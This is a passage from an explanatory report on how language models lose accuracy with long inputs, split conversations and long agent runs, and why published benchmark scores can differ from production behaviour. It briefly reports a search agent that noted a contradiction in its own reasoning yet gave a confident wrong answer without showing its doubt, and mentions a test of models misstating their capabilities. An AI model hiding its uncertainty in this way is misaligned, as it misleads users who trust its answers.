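Another approach keeps the question the same and changes only the text around the answer. *UNREAL* (2026) does this at ten lengths from 8,000 to 100 million tokens. The useful passages stay at the same relative position, such as a third of the way through, while the amount of other text grows. This controls for position and question difficulty. But a larger collection is more likely to contain a passage that resembles the right one, so the test doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of distractors.

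*LongBench Pro* (2026) uses 1,500 natural texts in English and Chinese and rates length and difficulty separately, so researchers can compare long and short texts of similar difficulty. However, the difficulty ratings depend on how well models performed. If length makes a question harder for models, part of that effect will be counted as difficulty, and the comparison will understate the harm from length.

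### Are distractor tests a guide to real use?

Real collections of documents often contain near-duplicates, such as successive drafts of a contract or monthly reports with the same headings. To find the current notice period, a model must tell the final lease from the drafts. MRCR measures a similar ability. Its poems are new, so a model cannot answer from memory. Testers can also generate new examples at any length and score them without relying on another model's judgment.

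ATLAS provides some evidence that these tests predict performance on other tasks. Across its 26 models, the ranking on MRCR at 128,000 tokens correlated at 0.70 with the ranking on question answering and 0.69 with the ranking on memory, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the correlation with code was only 0.07. Some models also ranked very differently on basic skills and applications. Kimi K2.6 was 18th on basic skills and 6th on applications, while GPT-5.2 was 3rd on basic skills and 12th on applications.

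Even the correlation with question answering is limited evidence about real use, because both tasks are artificial searches. Stronger models also tend to do better on most tests, which would produce some correlation even if the tests measured different abilities.

Artificial distractors can also make a task much harder or easier than it would be in real documents. Jain and Velingker added eight decoys to their word lists, each in alphabetical order except for one swapped pair. They either scattered the decoys through the list or grouped them around the right answer. They then repeated the experiment with words from real documents. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with all three models set to high reasoning effort.

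| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up words, no decoys | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Made-up words, scattered decoys | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Made-up words, grouped decoys | 98% | 70% | 64% |
| Real documents, no decoys | 61% | 36% | 6% |
| Real documents, scattered decoys | 49% | 36% | 11% |
| Real documents, grouped decoys | 93% | 68% | 56% |

Scattered decoys almost eliminated correct answers in the lists of made-up words but had much less effect in real documents. Grouped decoys helped in both cases, probably because they made the region around the answer stand out. Jain and Velingker conclude that the decoys are so harmful because they are scattered. But a shuffled list of 26,000 words should already contain hundreds of near-misses of this kind by chance, so it is unclear why eight more would have such a large effect. The drop in correct answers may depend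 on some other detail of how the lists were built.

Real documents also have headings, dates and file names that help readers find the right version. An agent with a search tool can use these to narrow down the text before reading it, but a model taking MRCR has to work from the whole conversation. A low MRCR score is therefore a better warning for someone who plans to paste a hundred similar contracts into one prompt than for someone whose software searches them first. The score is of little use to a programmer choosing a coding assistant.

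## Errors in long documents, conversations and agent runs

Single-prompt benchmarks mostly test whether a model can find and combine facts in a long input. In everyday use, people also ask about facts that are missing from a document, add requirements partway through a conversation and leave agents to work alone for hours. Forgetting and hallucination often occur together in these cases, because a model that has forgotten a fact or an instruction may make up something plausible in its place.

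### Questions the documents cannot answer

To show that a model has invented an answer, a tester must be certain that the answer is nowhere in the documents, which is hard to establish for hundreds of pages of real text. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) avoids this problem by generating the documents from known facts. A program fills a database with simulated facts, then uses fixed templates to turn them into documents and questions. No language model writes the documents or marks the replies. The program can also generate a new set at any time, so models cannot have memorized the answers in training.

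Some questions can be answered with a fact from one document, and others require a model to count, add up or compare facts from several. The rest are traps, which are about something that appears nowhere in the documents or a detail that a particular document leaves out. The fabrication rate is the share of traps that a model gets wrong. Unlike the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate, it covers only questions that have no answer.

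Roig tested 35 models with downloadable weights, using 172 billion tokens in all. Among the 26 models that could handle both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, overall accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points from the shorter length to the longer. Only the tiny Llama 3.2 1B improved, and it got fewer than 30% of the questions right at either length. The table shows five of the 26 models.

| | Accuracy, 32,000 tokens | Accuracy, 128,000 tokens | Fabrication, 32,000 tokens | Fabrication, 128,000 tokens |
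|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.5% | 90.5% | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 92.5% | 72.0% | 3.4% | 12.4% |
| GLM 4.7 | 86.4% | 83.2% | 17.6% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 38.4% | 41.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 44.2% | 40.0% | 32.2% |

Fabrication rose in 19 of the 26 models and fell in seven. Roig attributes much of the lost accuracy to this increase, but the published scores suggest it played a smaller role. At 32,000 tokens, trap questions, which have no answer, make up about a third of the overall score. If that share is the same at 128,000, the extra fabrication explains only about four of the 28 points that Llama 3.3 70B lost and three of the 20 that GLM 4.5 Air lost. The models lost the rest on questions that did have answers.

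The results were worse at 200,000 tokens, where all 11 models tested had fabrication rates of at least 10%. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 14% at 128,000 tokens to about 70%, and GLM 4.7's rose from 10% to 47%. GLM 4.7's context window is about 200,000 tokens, so at least part of this increase may be specific to the end of the window.

A model that finds facts well may still be bad at noticing when one is missing. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered 90 to 91% of the single-document questions correctly, but their lowest fabrication rates were 3% and 50%, respectively. The two models would score about the same on a test that hides a fact in a text and asks for it.

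Users often try to prevent fabrication by setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes its output less random. But in 53% of the combinations of model, length and hardware that Roig tested, a higher temperature produced less fabrication, though the difference was often small. A temperature of zero also made models more likely to get stuck repeating themselves in long contexts. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did so on 14% of questions at a temperature of zero, compared with 2% at a temperature of one.

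### Invented answers from newer models

Roig tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and ran the experiments around the end of 2025. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, updated August 2026) covers more recent models. It gives a model a long collection of company transcripts and a claim about one of them, such as a figure for DocuSign's carbon emissions. The transcript never discusses the subject, so the right response is "not mentioned". Other transcripts often contain similar figures for other companies, which a model could mistake for the figure in the claim.

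With inputs of about a million tokens, GPT-5.5 was right 98.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 was right 81.4% of the time at 850,000 tokens, and GPT-5.4-mini 33.3% at 250,000. The error rates may overstate how often models make things up, because a model also scores zero if it calls a claim false instead of unmentioned.

Dilmegani found no link between errors and the transcript's position in the input. But the test did not compare short inputs with long ones, so it cannot show whether longer inputs cause these models to make more things up. It does show that some models can avoid making things up at lengths far beyond those in Roig's study. Claude Fable 5 answered every question correctly, though it received the text as a file and searched it with tools instead of reading it all in its context window.

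The best models have also become much better at finding the right passage among similar ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 96.3% on the company's eight-request MRCR test for inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens. However, the test includes no unanswerable questions, so it doesn't measure how often the model invents an answer to one.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

People often leave details out of their first message and add them later. To measure how this affects models, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete requests into short pieces. In one maths problem, a boy named Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he will take to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then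 gives his speed, his target and the rate of melting in later messages.

The researchers presented each task as the original request, as a list of all the pieces in one message, and as a conversation with one piece per turn. Another model played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. The researchers ran every version ten times with each of 15 models, on six kinds of task, including programming, maths and summarizing documents.

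Scores were 39% lower on average when requests were split across a conversation than when the models received the original requests. Models given the reworded pieces as a list in one message kept about 95% of their original scores, so the rewording did little harm. On the programming tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.4 with the original requests, 95.7 with the list and 68.1 in conversation. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting a request into just two messages also lowered scores.

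A model's average score can fall because it has lost aptitude or because it has lost reliability. Suppose its average on ten tasks falls from 90% to 60%. It has lost aptitude if it now solves six of the tasks every time and never solves the other four. It has lost reliability if it can still solve nine but succeeds in only about two thirds of its attempts at those nine. Laban and colleagues measure aptitude by a model's 90th-percentile score across repeated runs, and unreliability by the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores.

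Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. The gap between a model's best and worst runs on the same task averaged about 50 points, so a model that fails in one conversation may succeed if the user starts again.

### The cost of answering too early

Models that gave their first full answer later in a conversation tended to have higher final scores. In programming and maths, those that first answered in the opening fifth of a conversation scored 30.9 on average, while those that waited until the last fifth scored 64.4. An early answer has to include guesses about details the user has not yet given. Laban and colleagues suggest that the model then builds on these guesses and confuses them with the user's requirements. HalluHard similarly found that some incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later ones.

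The researchers did not control when models answered, so the tasks may partly explain the difference in scores. Some problems may both lead models to answer early and be harder to solve. Another experiment provides better evidence that the earlier conversation hurts performance. The team repeated the user's requirements to two models, either by restating them all in a final message or by restating the earlier ones in every new message.

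| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, all repeated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| One piece per turn, earlier ones repeated each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |

Repeating all the requirements at the end helped both models, so they had probably lost track of some. But GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than when it received the same list in a new conversation. Since the final message contained every requirement, the gap probably came from the model's own earlier answers, which were still in the context window.

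Models' performance did not drop over multiple turns when they could complete each part of a task separately. Two models translated a ten-sentence document about as well when they received two sentences per turn as when they received the whole text at once. On tasks where performance did drop, the two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the others, and their longer replies left more room for assumptions.

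Laban and colleagues think real conversations may go worse than their simulated ones, because their simulated user always supplies every necessary detail in the end. But real users can also help in ways the simulated user did not, by pointing out a wrong answer or telling the model at the start that more details are coming.

### Newer models in conversation

Laban's team later repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the article describes the new loss as relative to the single-message list, whereas the original 39% was relative to the complete request. Measured against the list, the original loss was about 36%.

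Retrieving documents does not remove the problem either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that search a collection before they answer, with each question spread over several turns. Some systems did worse as soon as the question was reworded as a series of clues. Others found the right evidence but failed to use it across turns. At least one model kept nearly all its single-turn accuracy. With some search methods, combining the conversation into one question recovered all the lost accuracy.

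Other conversation tests show mixed results. In *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests whether personal agents keep using earlier evidence as a conversation changes, GPT-5's performance was nearly stable, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open models declined more. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) tests long Chinese conversations. GPT-5.5 had the highest main score, but strict accuracy was low across the 22 model configurations. Models favoured recent messages over earlier ones and often acted before a required condition was met.

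*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses patients' real follow-up questions about their health. GPT-5 scored 75 out of 100 on the first question but 59 on later ones. This drop is weaker evidence of forgetting than Laban and colleagues' result, because their test kept the task the same, while the follow-up questions here may be harder than the first.

OpenAI says its earlier models sometimes treated a mid-task message as a new goal and lost track of the original request. It says GPT-6 Astra is better at adding new requirements without dropping old ones, but its launch post includes no score for this. When a conversation has already gone wrong, the researchers recommend asking the model to summarize all the requests and starting a new chat from that summary, according to The Decoder.

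### Features lost while building a website

A model can also undo its own earlier work. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *FRONTALK*, had models build 100 websites, each over ten turns. In one conversation, the user first asks for a blog with a comment section, then for a "Like" button on each comment, then for a list of featured posts. A web agent tries out the features and checks them against 3,676 tests. The forgetting rate measures how much working functionality from the first nine turns is missing at the end:

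forgetting rate = 1 − (tests of earlier features passed by the final website) / (tests of those features passed when the model first built them)

If a website passes 40 such tests along the way but only 30 of them at the end, the rate is 25%. With written requests, the rate was 21.4% for GPT-4o, 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, 4.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and nearly 50% for some open models.

The losses usually began when several requests affected the same piece of code. In one example, a model correctly built a large banner in the fifth turn, but in the eighth it rewrote the file that controlled the site's appearance, and the old header came back. The two requests were compatible, but the model replaced its earlier code when it should have added to that code.

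Wu and colleagues distinguish damage to older features from the general effect of a long context by looking at how well models carried out each new request. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 became much worse at new requests as the conversation grew. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed fairly steady but still broke older features, so a model can handle a long input well enough to do the latest task and still damage what it built before.

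Repeating all earlier requests as a reminder cut GPT-4o's forgetting rate from 21.4% to 6.3%. AceCoder, the method introduced in the same study, reduced it to 0.4%. In AceCoder, an agent tests the website against every request so far after each turn and reports any faults, and the model then rebuilds the site. When the agent checked only the latest request, the forgetting rate was still 16.1%. The method takes more computing because the number of requests to check grows with every turn.

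Working in turns sometimes helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 75% of the tests when it built the sites step by step and 57% when it received all the requests at once. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse step by step, passing 46% compared with 78% all at once. Each request in this test is detailed enough to carry out when it arrives, whereas the models in Laban and colleagues' test often had to guess. When the simulated user gave details only in reply to direct questions, GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 56% to 24%.

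### Search agents that stop too soon

An agent that searches the web fills its context window with its own reasoning and the pages it reads. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how such searches end. They tested four open models with context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens on three sets of difficult questions. They classified each ending by the final answer and the last reasoning before it.

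Wrong answers were more often confident in short runs. As runs grew longer, models increasingly gave up or gave a wrong answer despite doubts in their reasoning. This happened long before the context window was full. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require extensive web searching, 45 to 53% of runs by three of the models and 58% of runs by GLM-4.7 ended in one of these two ways.

In one case, an agent had to identify who governed a state in 2005. The clues included that the state had the lowest population density in its country and shared a border of more than 800 kilometres with a neighbouring state. The agent assumed the country was the United States and chose Alaska, although it noted in its reasoning that Alaska borders no other US state. Its final answer was simply "Frank H. Murkowski", a former governor of Alaska. The expected answer was Shilendra Kumar Singh, an Indian governor.

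The model had detected the contradiction but left it out of its answer. An answer like this is a hallucination if the user does not see the model's uncertainty, whereas giving up is a form of abstention.

Long runs may go wrong more often partly because harder questions take longer to research. But the models also stopped early on questions they had answered correctly in most of their other attempts. For runs of similar length, they were more likely to stop early if more of their steps had made no progress. Telling them to keep searching, up to twice per run, had almost no effect. GLM-4.7's rate on BrowseComp fell only from 58.2% to 57.8%.

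### What context management changed

If a record of failed attempts makes an agent stop, removing part of that record might help. Xia and colleagues compared seven ways of doing this. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-397B on BrowseComp with none of these methods and with each of three. The column for other wrong answers is calculated from the rest.

| | Correct | Gave up, or wrong with doubts | Other wrong answers (derived) | No answer | Tool calls per run |
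|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history kept | 35.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% | 0% | 22 |
| Summary at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 2.4% | 13.0% | 38.0% | 58 |
| Older tool results deleted, with summaries | 48.2% | 16.2% | 18.0% | 17.6% | 47 |
| Separate sub-agents | 54.0% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 30.4% | 57 |

In the last method, the main agent gives parts of the search to sub-agents, which return only a summary. All three methods raised accuracy and greatly reduced early stopping, but the agents used at least twice as many tool calls, and many reached the 100-turn limit without an answer. The share of confident wrong answers changed much less, and it rose with two of the methods.

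Some of the improvement probably comes from searching longer. A comparison of summary thresholds supports this. When the agent waited until 64,000 tokens to summarize, it gave up or answered with doubts in 20.2% of runs, compared with 2.4% when it summarized earlier, but its accuracy was almost the same (45.0% compared with 46.6%). With earlier summaries, most of the runs that would have ended in giving up or doubt went unfinished instead.

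The best method also depended on the model. Sub-agents worked best for Qwen3.5, but for GLM-4.7 they were less accurate on average than any other method.

Another approach leaves the history unchanged and discards runs that end with the model giving up or expressing doubt. Xia and colleagues ran each search eight times and took the most common answer, which gave Qwen3.5 an accuracy of 52.7% on BrowseComp. When they discarded those runs first, accuracy rose to 62.3%. This requires access to the model's reasoning, so the study left out closed models, which usually hide it.

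### Summaries and searchable notes

Compaction is the most familiar form of context management, but its summaries can lose important details. According to OpenAI, each compaction can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves.

For example, an agent might find that a change to a program fixes a crash but prevents people with older phones from logging in. If the summary records only that the change "did not work", the fact that it fixed the crash is lost. If the next summary omits the change altogether, the agent may try it again. These losses accumulate because each summary is based on the previous one. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a detail, the detail has only a 59% chance of remaining after five summaries.

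Lost details can also lead to hallucination, as with the invented web address described earlier. Deleting old material can work better than summarizing it. On BrowseComp-Plus, where agents search a fixed collection of documents, GLM-4.7 got 80.2% right when the software deleted all but the latest tool results. With the three methods that relied on summaries alone, it got 73 to 74% right and used more tool calls. An agent can often look up a deleted page again, but a poor summary may mislead it.

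With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave Codex, its programming tool, an alternative to repeatedly compressing everything into a single summary. The model keeps notes that carry over from one context window to the next, and it can search earlier windows for a requirement or test result that it left out of its notes. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks.

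Searchable history preserves the exact wording of earlier requests, which a check like AceCoder's needs. But the model still has to detect that information is missing before it can search for it, and a mistake in its notes could cause errors for the rest of the project. OpenAI's launch post does not compare the new system with ordinary compaction, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

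## Why preview results can fail to hold in production

A test result describes one checkpoint, run with particular settings and servers on a particular set of questions. In production, the maker may have replaced the checkpoint or lowered the reasoning effort, users may ask questions unlike those in the test, and the software that runs the model may have faults. Each of these causes needs a different check.

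### When the tested model is not the released one

In April 2025 Meta published the weights of Llama 4 Maverick. It advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. But the score came from an "experimental chat version", not the released weights. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of public documents about the models, treats such claims as marketing and separates them from Meta's test results for the released versions.

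LMArena's operators responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the entry "to optimize for human preference" (quoted on Simon Willison's blog, 2025). They added the released version to the leaderboard and changed their policies. Meta's announcement, also quoted there, had mentioned the experimental version only in passing, in a list of Maverick's strengths.

By 12 April the released version ranked 32nd, although models' scores often differed only marginally (The Decoder, 2025). Meta denied inflating its results, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the company had "fudged" them, as reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026).

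*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that LMArena let some companies test several private versions at once without having to release them, and that Meta did so just before the Llama 4 launch. Picking the highest of many scores favours versions that scored well by luck. If a company enters ten equally good versions and chance moves each score by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average.

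This case shows that a model's name is not enough to identify which version was tested. It cannot show whether the released Maverick hallucinated more than the experimental version, because LMArena measures which responses voters prefer.

User complaints are weaker evidence of a changed checkpoint. Some users said Gemini 2.5 Pro got worse when Google moved it from preview to general availability in 2025. These reports are anecdotal, and a lower effort setting, a serving fault or a run of harder questions could have given the same impression.

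### Checking which model answers

A user who has only a model's name and its replies can still learn a lot about which model is running. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identifies models by their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Most models give the same few answers, but each also has some unusual ones that it repeats. If most models answer "lavender", one may repeatedly answer "petrichor".

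Parikh first asked 94 models the same questions eight times each and counted their answers. To identify an unknown model, the method gives each of the 94 a score for every new answer and adds up the scores:

score for one answer = log [(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)]

In this formula, n is how often the candidate gave that answer before, N is how many times it answered the question, and V is the number of different answers that all the models gave, plus one. Suppose one candidate gave "petrichor" in six of eight replies, another never gave it, and V is 20. The fractions are 0.61 and 0.01, so a single "petrichor" multiplies the odds of the first candidate over the second by 61. With 40 answers, the method picked the right model 92.5% of the time.

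In October 2026 Parikh used it to audit 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosting companies. An endpoint is one company's connection to one model. The answers matched the advertised model at 92 of them. One of the other four, sold as Llama 4 Maverick, was running Google's Gemma 4. Two of its three replies identified the model as Gemma 4, and it billed 20, 43 and 24 tokens for three test messages, the same as Gemma 4 does. Maverick splits text differently and bills 15, 40 and 21 tokens for the same messages.

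The host replied that it was running Meta's official release, but did not address the token counts. The endpoint had disappeared from OpenRouter by 20 October. On the day of the audit, OpenRouter was left to choose the host for ten calls to Maverick, and four of them showed Gemma's token counts. Anyone who tested Maverick that way would have measured a mixture of two companies' models.

The method has trouble telling closely related models apart. On two of three runs, Mistral's own endpoint for Mistral Small 3.2 looked more like a later release, Mistral Small 2603. Parikh could not determine whether Mistral was running the newer model under the old name or adding text that changed the older model's answers.

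A preview and its official release are also closely related, so comparing their replies directly over time may work better. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two sets of replies to the same prompts, which can come from two hosts or from one host on two dates. In simplified form, the test counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. Suppose two July replies match in 20 positions on average, two August replies also match in 20, but a July reply and an August reply match in only 15. The distance between the months is 20 + 20 − 2 × 15 = 10. Shuffling the dates many times and recalculating the distance shows how often chance alone would produce one that large.

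With about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test detected altered models a median of 77% of the time. After a small Llama model was further trained with a single pass through 1,000 examples of computer code, the test detected the change in its continuations of Wikipedia paragraphs more than half the time. A customer who had saved DeepSeek V4-Pro's replies in July 2026 could have used this test in late August, when the same model name referred to new weights.

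A test can show that an endpoint's output has changed without showing that it has got worse. In *AgentProv* (2026), five of nine endpoints billed for more text than the auditors had sent, a sign that the host had added hidden instructions. Gao's test flagged all five, although added instructions can change a model's replies without any change to its weights. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found little detectable link between how far a host's output had drifted from a reference and its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. A positive result is therefore a reason to rerun a hallucination test, which is the only way to learn whether the hallucination rate has changed.

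### The best score at any setting

Even the right checkpoint can perform differently with other settings. The scores in OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra, including the 96.3% on MRCR mentioned earlier, are "the maximum at any effort", according to a note below the table. OpenAI ran the tests in its research environment or through its API, and warns that ChatGPT may give slightly different output because its instructions and tools differ. The version of the comparison model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in ChatGPT's ordinary chat also differs slightly from the one in the table.

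A model's hallucination rate can depend heavily on its reasoning effort. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was nearly twice as high with reasoning switched off as at high effort. A company that published only the high-effort figure would understate the rate for people who use the model without reasoning.

Many people never change the effort setting. When Anthropic made medium effort the default in its programming tool Claude Code, it added several notices saying that users could change it. Anthropic acknowledges in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that most users stayed at medium. DeepSeek tested the official V4-Pro at maximum effort, but the model's default is one level lower.

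The harness can matter even more. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed* gives three scores for the official model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on multistep command-line tasks.

| Tester | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek Harness, with only a command line and a file editor | 87.9% |
| Artificial Analysis | Terminus 2, an open-source harness | 78.7% |
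| Vals AI | Its own harness | 54.7% |

This test measures agent work, not hallucination, but it gives an idea of how much a harness can change a score. In DeepSeek's own tests, the preview scored 72.1% and the official model scored about 16 points higher. Comparing that preview score with the Vals AI result would make the official model seem 17 points worse. The testers may have differed in other ways too, so the harness may not explain the whole gap between their results.

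Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, found smaller but still large effects on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. Changing the harness changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Wording matters less on simple question sets. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and sampling settings. The test has only 198 questions, so this variation could have been chance.

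Some settings are hidden from the customer. Parikh sent models the one-line question "What is today's date?" and was billed for 12 tokens with GPT-4o and 1,247 with Grok 4.7. Almost all of the 1,247 were for text that Parikh had not written and could not see. Such text might tell a model to be brief, to be cautious or to cite sources, and any of these instructions could affect hallucination. Billed token counts do not reveal everything a model receives. GPT-5.5 gave the correct date, but Parikh was billed for only 11 tokens, so the model must have received the date without a charge.

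To measure the effect of a setting, a tester has to change only that setting. DeepSeek made this easier by publishing its harness. For closed products, the nearest equivalent is to run the same questions through both the API and the app at their default settings.

### A hallucination rate that changed twice

A published figure can change even when nobody has announced a new model or test. OpenAI published its launch post for GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026, then took it down and republished it later that afternoon. Forlini compared archived copies of the post.

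| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| 3 September, 5:20 p.m. | 2.0% | 9.4% |
| Evening of 4 September | 4.2% | 12.2% |

OpenAI told Forlini that it had taken the post down for reasons unrelated to the scores. It said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact checkpoint, the harness and the run, and that it had corrected the figures to give its best estimate of how the available model performs. This explanation is reasonable in general, but it does not identify what changed in the hallucination test. Both models' rates fell and then returned to exactly their earlier values, which looks more like a switch between two sets of results than random variation in one model.

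The difference matters because small changes in a low rate can look like large improvements. Sol's rate was about three times Astra's in the first version and nearly five times Astra's in the second.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that Astra's system card gives barely any details of the test and omits the number of items. Without that number, readers cannot tell whether the difference between 4.2% and 2% is more than chance. On a test with 200 items, those rates would mean about eight errors and four, a gap that chance could easily produce. With 5,000 items, they would mean 210 errors and 100, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance.

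The test may measure how often a model misstates its own capabilities, rather than how often it makes errors about the world. OpenAI lists the test under "alignment", and the same post describes an evaluation in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misstate its capabilities. That matches the ratio of 12.2% to 4.2%. If the two are the same test, the result is little evidence of how often Astra gets a date or a citation wrong.

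Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the checkpoint, settings and grading are still changing. Chen would like companies to report what they changed whenever they revise a score. Until they do, archived copies are the best way to notice a revision, and readers who quote a launch figure should note the date and time of the version they used.

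### Questions that the tests leave out

A model can also perform differently in production because users ask different questions from those in the test. Testers often keep only questions that models get wrong, so the resulting error rates don't estimate how often a model errs in ordinary use. The mix of questions can even change which of two checkpoints has the lower error rate. The table illustrates this with made-up error rates for a preview and an official release. In this example, half the test questions are about obscure subjects, compared with 5% of users' questions.

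| | Common subjects | Obscure subjects | Test | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | 2% | 30% | 16% | 3.4% |
| Official release | 4% | 20% | 12% | 4.8% |

The official release does better than the preview on the test but worse in real use. Its error rate fell by a third on obscure subjects but doubled on common ones, which users mostly ask about. Publishing a separate error rate for each kind of question would reveal this, and a company could then weight the rates by how often its customers ask each kind.

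Requests also vary in length and type. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, analysed requests sent in the last quarter of 2025 through AI Ping, their company's service for measuring and choosing between hosts. They found that input and output lengths differed greatly between applications. A test of short questions therefore covers little of what an application for reading long documents does.

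The most direct check is to grade the answers to a sample of real requests, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT conversations. But when few answers are wrong, grading mistakes can make up much of the measured error rate, and privacy rules may limit which conversations a company can read. Asking the finished product the same questions repeatedly, as Full Fact did every day for ten weeks, avoids the privacy problem but covers only those questions.

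Real users also create situations that testers did not think to include. For example, one of the faults that Anthropic reported in 2026 appeared when a user left a programming session idle for more than an hour.

### Faults and changes at Anthropic

Anthropic has published two unusually detailed accounts of problems that made its products worse without any retraining. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers faults in the systems that run Anthropic's models. An update of 23 April 2026 covers changes to Claude Code and two related products.

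| What happened | When | Models | Extent that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for a different context window | From 5 August 2025, with fixes from 4 to 18 September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting produced stray characters | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | No share given |
| A bug dropped likely tokens | From 25 August 2025, with fixes on 4 and 12 September | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | No share given |
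| Default effort went from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Most users kept the default |
| Claude Code discarded earlier reasoning on every turn | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| New instructions limited the length of replies | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | A 3% drop on one test |

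The routing fault began when Anthropic's systems sent some short requests to servers intended for an upcoming context window of one million tokens. A routine load-balancing change then made this much more common. The worst hour was on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

A fault that affects few requests can still affect many users. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted independently, a user who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance that at least one is misrouted. In practice, a request that followed a misrouted one was likely to go to the same wrong server, so the errors clustered and some users had a much worse experience than others.

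The fault's frequency also depended on the platform. At its peak, it affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock but fewer than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, so a tester who used Vertex AI would almost certainly have missed it.

The bug that dropped likely tokens could directly cause false statements. A model normally picks each token from among the most likely ones. If the bug dropped the correct digit in a year, the model would have to write a wrong one, even though it had given the correct digit the highest probability. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most likely token, and added a workaround. In August 2025 it fixed what it thought was the cause and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed another bug, in a fast method for finding the most likely tokens. Anthropic does not report whether hallucinations increased.

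Users first reported problems in early August, but Anthropic could not tell these reports from ordinary complaints until they became more frequent late in the month. Its tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Small faults are also hard to detect in noisy scores. Even if all of the 0.8% of requests that were misrouted had failed, a test score would have fallen by less than a point. By chance, the score of a model that usually gets 70% on a 1,000-question test varies with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Privacy controls also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

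Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. It promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on its production systems, where they could catch a routing error.

### How Claude Code came to forget

The 2026 problems were different because Anthropic had made two of the three changes on purpose. It lowered the default effort because high effort sometimes made Claude Code appear frozen. Its own tests had found that lower effort slightly reduced performance and greatly shortened waits for most tasks. Users disagreed with the trade-off, and the company restored the higher default after five weeks.

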